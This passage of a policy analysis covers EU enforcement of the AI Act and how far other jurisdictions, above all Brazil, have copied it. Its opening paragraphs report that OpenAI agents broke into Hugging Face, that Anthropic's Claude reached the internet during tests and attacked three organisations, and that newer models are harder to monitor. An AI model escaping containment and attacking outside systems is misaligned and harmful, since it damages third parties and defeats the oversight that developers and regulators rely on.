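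The summer's incidents gave the Commission two obvious places to start enforcement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

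Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). By 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX had reported the demand for information in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Uuk notes that the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had signed the whole Code, but they were still the first to face this kind of scrutiny.

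On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The Act may not cover the two incidents because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews had already asked in October whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts had questioned that reading. It may also matter whether the models were on sale in the EU, and the Commission declined to say in September which versions were available there.

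Whether the research exemption covers these tests will decide how far the Act reaches into American laboratories. If it does, the Act's duties would matter only once a developer prepares a model for sale, and American law and the company's own judgement would still govern its conduct before then. If the Commission can instead regulate how OpenAI contains its agents during a test, the rule would protect Hugging Face, an American company, as much as any European one, because OpenAI can't secure its test environments for Europeans only. OpenAI and Anthropic also have strong reasons of their own to prevent another escape, so a general improvement in their testing would be poor evidence of EU influence. It would be more telling if they adopted a specific measure that the Commission had demanded and they had resisted.

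## Have other governments adopted rules like the AI Act, and did advocacy groups help?

Few governments have copied the AI Act closely. Brazil's Senate passed the nearest equivalent in December 2024, but the bill was still waiting in the lower house in November 2026. Most countries and American states that have enacted AI laws chose lighter rules. Advocacy groups helped shape the Brazilian bill. Most of them were Brazilian, though some of their money came from abroad.

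### How to recognise a copy

Two AI laws can be similar because they drew on the same sources. The EU took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the definition in Brazil's bill is close to the OECD's too. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, also points to shared ideas about regulating risk that lawmakers anywhere can use. So a law that sorts AI by risk may not have been influenced by the EU. Better evidence of EU influence would be features specific to the AI Act, such as a ban on live facial recognition with the same exceptions, or special treatment for general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk".

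Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* describes two ways for EU rules to enter foreign law. A legislature can emulate them, as in Greenleaf's example of Chile, or the EU can get its standards into an international agreement, which other governments then write into their own laws. Greenleaf also includes the direct legal reach of EU rules and voluntary adoption by companies, but neither requires a foreign government to act.

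Almada lists several things that could move a legislature towards the EU's approach. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, and the EU can promote its approach in treaty talks, train foreign regulators or help to build their institutions. Almada also expects friction. A country may want the EU's checks on high-risk systems but lack the engineers and lawyers to run them, some companies will lobby against the rules, and some legislators will want a national solution. Almada expects the AI Act to have some influence abroad, but less than the GDPR.

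### Where the laws stand

| Jurisdiction | Status | Like the AI Act | Unlike the AI Act | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, and transparency duties | No bans, no compulsory outside audit, low fines | Weak: similar vocabulary |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Transparency as a principle | No risk levels, bans or fines | Very weak |
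| Brazil | Senate passed it in 2024; lower house still considering it | Bans, a high-risk list, impact assessments, a systemic-risk category | Payment to copyright holders, broader individual rights | Strong |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | No list of banned uses | Strong: the minister cited the Act |
| Peru | Law of 2023, detailed rules of 2025 | Risk levels, including forbidden uses | Weak oversight | Moderate |
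| Colorado | Adopted in 2024, then postponed | Duties on developers and users of high-risk systems | No bans, no rules for general-purpose models | Moderate: lawyers see EU influence |
| California and New York | California's SB 53 in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models | No risk levels or bans | Weak |

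CEPA found that, apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the Act. In 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to its bill partly to align it with the AI Act, but the bill later lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which CEPA doesn't mention, adopted laws in late 2025 that sort AI systems by risk. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it takes part in the EU's single market and has to take over much of its law, so its decision is little evidence that other countries find the Act attractive.

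South Korea's AI law uses vocabulary similar to the EU AI Act's but differs from it considerably. Its full English name, given in *Audit Cards* (2025), refers to both developing AI and building trust, and CEPA describes tax breaks and research money that accompany the law. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the ministry and may choose to seek outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the EU can fine a company €15 million or more for breaking its high-risk rules, about 700 times as much. The study of requests for personal data in Canada suggested that companies respond mainly to the fines they expect, so large developers may take the Korean duties less seriously than the European ones.

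CEPA says few governments have followed the EU partly because the Act combines product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which even European lawyers find hard to interpret. It adds that companies have to pay for much of their compliance before they sell anything, while Britain and Japan let firms release a product and monitor it afterwards. But CEPA acknowledges that a single widely reported failure could lead governments to use the EU's text as a template.

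Peru passed its first AI law in July 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act took effect, so its legislators could draw only on drafts of the Act. CEPA reports that analysts doubt Peru has the oversight to enforce its rules. The spiral model of human rights would predict this gap between commitment and compliance.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's first attempt at an AI law did not follow the EU. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, approved bill 21/2020 in 2021, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*. The bill consisted mainly of principles. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in Network Coalition) campaigned against it. Its petition, also published in English, called the original text "a mere letter of principles" that would prevent real regulation. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations and has worked on AI rules since 2020, according to its *Pílulas de Conhecimento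 sobre IA* (2025).

In February 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of legal experts to draft a replacement for the Chamber's bill. Their draft became bill 2338/2023. CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* credits pressure from civil society for the Senate's hearings. CIVICUS is a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the Senate had also heard academic criticism of the first bill.

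The commission's membership is better evidence of influence. Bruno Bioni, co-director of the research group Data Privacy Brasil, was a member and helped write the first draft of Brazil's legislation. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) confirms that the group took part in the drafting. Rights groups in Brussels, by contrast, mostly had to persuade officials to write what they wanted.

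The text that Brazil's Senate passed resembles the EU's law. It bans systems that exploit vulnerable people, predict crime from someone's personality or past, or let public authorities score citizens. It also bans live facial recognition in public, except to find victims or missing people, to meet a grave and imminent threat, or to investigate crimes with a judge's permission. These exceptions are close to the EU's three, which suggests that the drafters drew on the EU's law. The senators then added others, including for recapturing escaped defendants and catching suspects in the act.

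Other parts of the bill have no equivalent in the original Act. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that developers would have to pay copyright owners. The bill bans autonomous weapons, which the EU left out along with other military uses. It also bans systems that enable the production of child abuse material, which the Senate approved about a year and a half before the EU adopted a similar ban in the Digital Omnibus. People affected by any high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* says the commission aimed for a proposal suited to Brazil, and Hungria, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, finds that the country sought a hybrid model.

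In a joint letter with Access Now in July 2024, the coalition told Brazilian lawmakers that the bill took account of developments abroad, and that similar rules in different countries would make it easier for organisations to adapt to Brazil's. The letter shows Brazilian advocates using the EU's approach to support their own case, but it doesn't show that any senator was persuaded.

### What Brazilian groups won and lost

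Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338 unanimously on 10 December 2024. Zanatta and Rielli report that on 28 November its rapporteur, the senator responsible for the text, removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. He later rejected amendments that would have deleted the copyright rules. Rights groups had defended those rules with famous allies, including the musicians Chico Buarque and Caetano Veloso.

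Technology companies won other changes. According to CIVICUS, the Senate dropped content recommendation systems from the high-risk list and removed most references to "information integrity" after companies and opposition politicians equated them with censorship. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor whom CIVICUS interviewed, points to the cost of lobbying. Most Brazilian civil society groups are in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo or the north-east, far from Brasília, where companies can afford to be present all the time.

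The groups lost on facial recognition in much the same way as their counterparts in Brussels. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the exceptions throughout 2024. In May that year the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) sent the rapporteur a submission together with a criminal justice network, public defenders' researchers and the campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Get my face out of your sights"), but the exceptions stayed. By mid-December 2025 the lower house's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had proposed to loosen the rules further, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). Brazilian police already use the technology widely, so the groups, like those in Europe, were asking politicians to take away a tool the state had.

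Advocates complain that the lower house has given them too little opportunity to take part. Its committee held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In December, 49 organisations asked Ribeiro to release his text early enough for them to study it, and objected that the first hearing had included only one member of a civil society group.

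The vote has been delayed repeatedly. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed with Ribeiro to hold it on 27 May 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that in June he postponed it until the two houses reached a deal. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) then reported a delay until after the October elections. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive clauses and the electoral calendar. Meanwhile, Brazil's medical council and telecoms regulator have written their own AI rules.

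### Foreign allies in Brazil

International groups supported the Brazilian campaign but did not lead it. Access Now belongs to the coalition, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, and issued the July 2024 letter jointly with it. The 49 signatories of December 2025 included four international organizations or their branches: ARTICLE 19's South American office, the Brazilian branch of the community radio association AMARC, Reporters Without Borders and the video rights group WITNESS. All the named senders of the May 2024 submission on the Senate's text were Brazilian.

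Foreign funding probably mattered more than foreign signatures. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) records that its research arm began in late 2019 with support from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now. Luminate, the campaign group Eko and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation funded the project behind Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2024), who argue in *Key Themes in AI Regulation* for making Brazilian rules compatible with those elsewhere. Bioni had also been a study visitor at the EU's data protection board and at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which is close to Almada's idea of influence through training. Even if the donors dictated nothing, they helped ensure that a Brazilian group had years of research behind it when the debate over bill 2338 began.

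Business interests used similar channels. CIPL, a data policy think tank funded by companies and a law firm, answered the EU's consultation on the AI Act in 2021 and sent Brazil ten recommendations in 2022. It was encouraged to find them in many parts of bill 2338 (CIPL, 2024). Both CIPL and the rights groups wanted risk-based regulation, so neither can take sole credit for it.

The campaign against facial recognition was more international. Amnesty International (2021) lists Access Now, EDRi and Brazil's consumer institute IDEC among the partners behind a call for a worldwide ban on mass biometric surveillance, which more than 170 organisations supported. The following year, ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022) warned that the EU's choice would affect such surveillance "in every corner of the globe". Lawmakers in the EU and Brazil then wrote bans with exceptions for the police. The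 campaigners may have helped to get a ban onto both agendas, but they could not prevent the exceptions.

An earlier Brazilian bill on online platforms gives reason to doubt that foreign support can get a law passed. International organisations supported it in a letter published by Desinformante (2023), and its May 2023 version cited the EU's Digital Services Act heavily, but the bill stalled. *The Brussels Effect in Brazil*, which draws on interviews with Brazilian experts who took part in the debate, finds that the EU law had limited influence, partly because critics thought it didn't address Brazil's own disputes over platforms' liability.

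### American states

Colorado's AI law of May 2024 comes closest to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. Companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Almada notes that American lawyers described the law as influenced by the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit with corporate funders and an office in Brussels, convened a working group on AI for state legislators, including the Colorado bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. European ideas could have reached Colorado through this working group, but a drafter's testimony or a copied clause would be needed to show that they did. The governor signed the law with reservations, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

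California keeps a better record than Brussels of who backs a bill, because the legislature's analyses name the outside organisations that sponsor it. Encode, an American group founded by young activists, co-sponsored SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Yoshua Bengio also supported SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The European Commission appointed Bengio to help write its Code of Practice at almost the same time.

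The overlap between California and the EU therefore consists largely of people and arguments. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, eleven weeks after the EU's Code of Practice appeared, and both ask developers of the most powerful models for a safety framework. But leading companies had been writing such frameworks since 2023, so Californian legislators did not need a European model. SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code mainly requires them to give the documents to the AI Office.

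New York's legislature wrote its own bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only after securing changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. American states seem to be copying California on the duties that safety groups care about most. That weakens the case for lobbying in Brussels to influence American developers. FLI and its allies could campaign in California, where many of these companies are based and residents can vote state legislators out.

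### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Peru, took part in the negotiations. A treaty works more slowly than EU law. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, an EU regulation binds companies and individuals directly, whereas a government that joins the treaty still has to carry it out through its own laws and measures.

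Civil society groups attended the plenary sessions as observers. They included ECNL, which also worked on the AI Act, and the Washington-based Center for AI and Digital Policy. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, had led EPIC when that group campaigned for the GDPR. But in early 2023 governments moved the drafting into a smaller group open only to states, reportedly at the request of the United States. The observers could still comment on drafts, but they couldn't attend the negotiations.

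The groups lost on the two points they pressed hardest. They wanted the treaty to cover private companies in the same way as public authorities, but each government may choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to companies or to deal with companies through other measures. They also opposed the national security exemption, which governments kept. The treaty does require remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected, and it provides for public consultation, but human rights lawyers in the Council of Europe would probably have wanted both even without the groups' advocacy.

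The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the ten signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry it out.

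Greenleaf sees such an agreement as an indirect way for EU standards to spread. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU tried to shape the convention to resemble the AI Act. So far, however, the treaty may be helping governments avoid adopting rules like the Act's. According to CEPA, Switzerland has rejected the EU's approach and plans to carry out the convention through small changes to existing laws. Japan signed the convention and then passed a law without fines. Both can say that they meet an international standard on AI and human rights without adopting the EU's audits, technical files or bans.

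### The case against exporting EU rules

Almada and Radu are more worried that the AI Act will spread than that it won't. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed its methods from product safety law, which defines risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. That formula works for faulty appliances but poorly for rights, because some harms to rights can't be measured and others build up from many small acts that each look harmless. The developer usually checks its own system, and private standards bodies fill in much of the detail. A country that copies the Act also copies these weaknesses, although its own parliament may have full power to protect rights directly.

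Brazil's bill suggests that legislators can avoid this problem. They took the risk levels from the EU's AI Act but added rights that individuals could use themselves, which a coalition of Brazilian groups had insisted on. The danger seems greater in countries with few advocacy groups of their own, where officials might adopt the EU's text almost unchanged.

ITIF, which takes funding from technology companies, instead attacks the export of EU rules because it considers them too strict. It accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism", claiming that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing. The EU's record on adequacy decisions, which let companies transfer personal data out of the EU freely, gives this claim some support. ITIF counted 16 of these decisions in early 2026, and Argentina and Uruguay were the only Global South countries covered.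 Kenya still had no decision, although the EU had supported its data protection law and praised it as a model.

ITIF's evidence of economic damage is much weaker. It cites a study which found that data restrictions reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so copying it can't explain most of that loss. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy status for governments to seek, which leaves less room for coercion.

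Companies could still push governments to adopt similar rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan firms selling AI in Europe will have to comply, and will then ask their own government to impose the same costs on local competitors. Compliance would take money and skilled staff that Guatemala may lack. The prediction also depends on the country having enough AI exporters to form a lobby.

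*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) and ITIF both object that frameworks such as the AI Act are gaining influence without the involvement of most of the countries they may affect. This is a good objection to how the EU makes its rules, and it also supports letting groups from Kenya or Guatemala take part in EU rulemaking, which critics of foreign lobbying tend to oppose.

Supporters of the Brazilian bill answer the charge of imperialism by saying that Brazilians asked for it. The 49 organisations that wrote in December 2025 based their case on harm in Brazil, citing police who detained Black Brazilians after false face matches and fraudsters who deceived elderly people with cloned voices. They also wanted payment for Brazilian artists. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2023) at New York University suggested that Brazil's approach could itself inspire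 laws in the Global South.

### Pressure from Washington and doubts in Brussels

The Trump administration has opposed strict technology rules abroad and in American states. Almada cites an early presidential action in 2025 against EU regulation that the administration considered unfair. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, singling out Colorado's. State legislators who want to copy the EU now risk a federal lawsuit as well as opposition from companies.

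US trade pressure didn't stop Brazil's lower house from passing a separate bill that would give the country's competition authority, Cade, more power over the largest digital platforms. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the pressure was growing. Three days later, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that deputies had approved the bill, even though it could cover Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft. It now goes to the Senate. Fear of US pressure therefore can't be the whole reason the same chamber has left the AI bill waiting for nearly two years.

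The EU has also made its model harder to recommend by postponing its high-risk rules. A Brazilian deputy who wants a weaker bill can now ask why Brazil should impose such duties on its companies before Europe does. Supporters can reply that the EU delayed them mainly because technical standards weren't ready, and that it kept the bans and the rules for general-purpose models in force. But Brazil has no finished standards for high-risk AI either, so its regulators would face the same problem soon after the bill became law.
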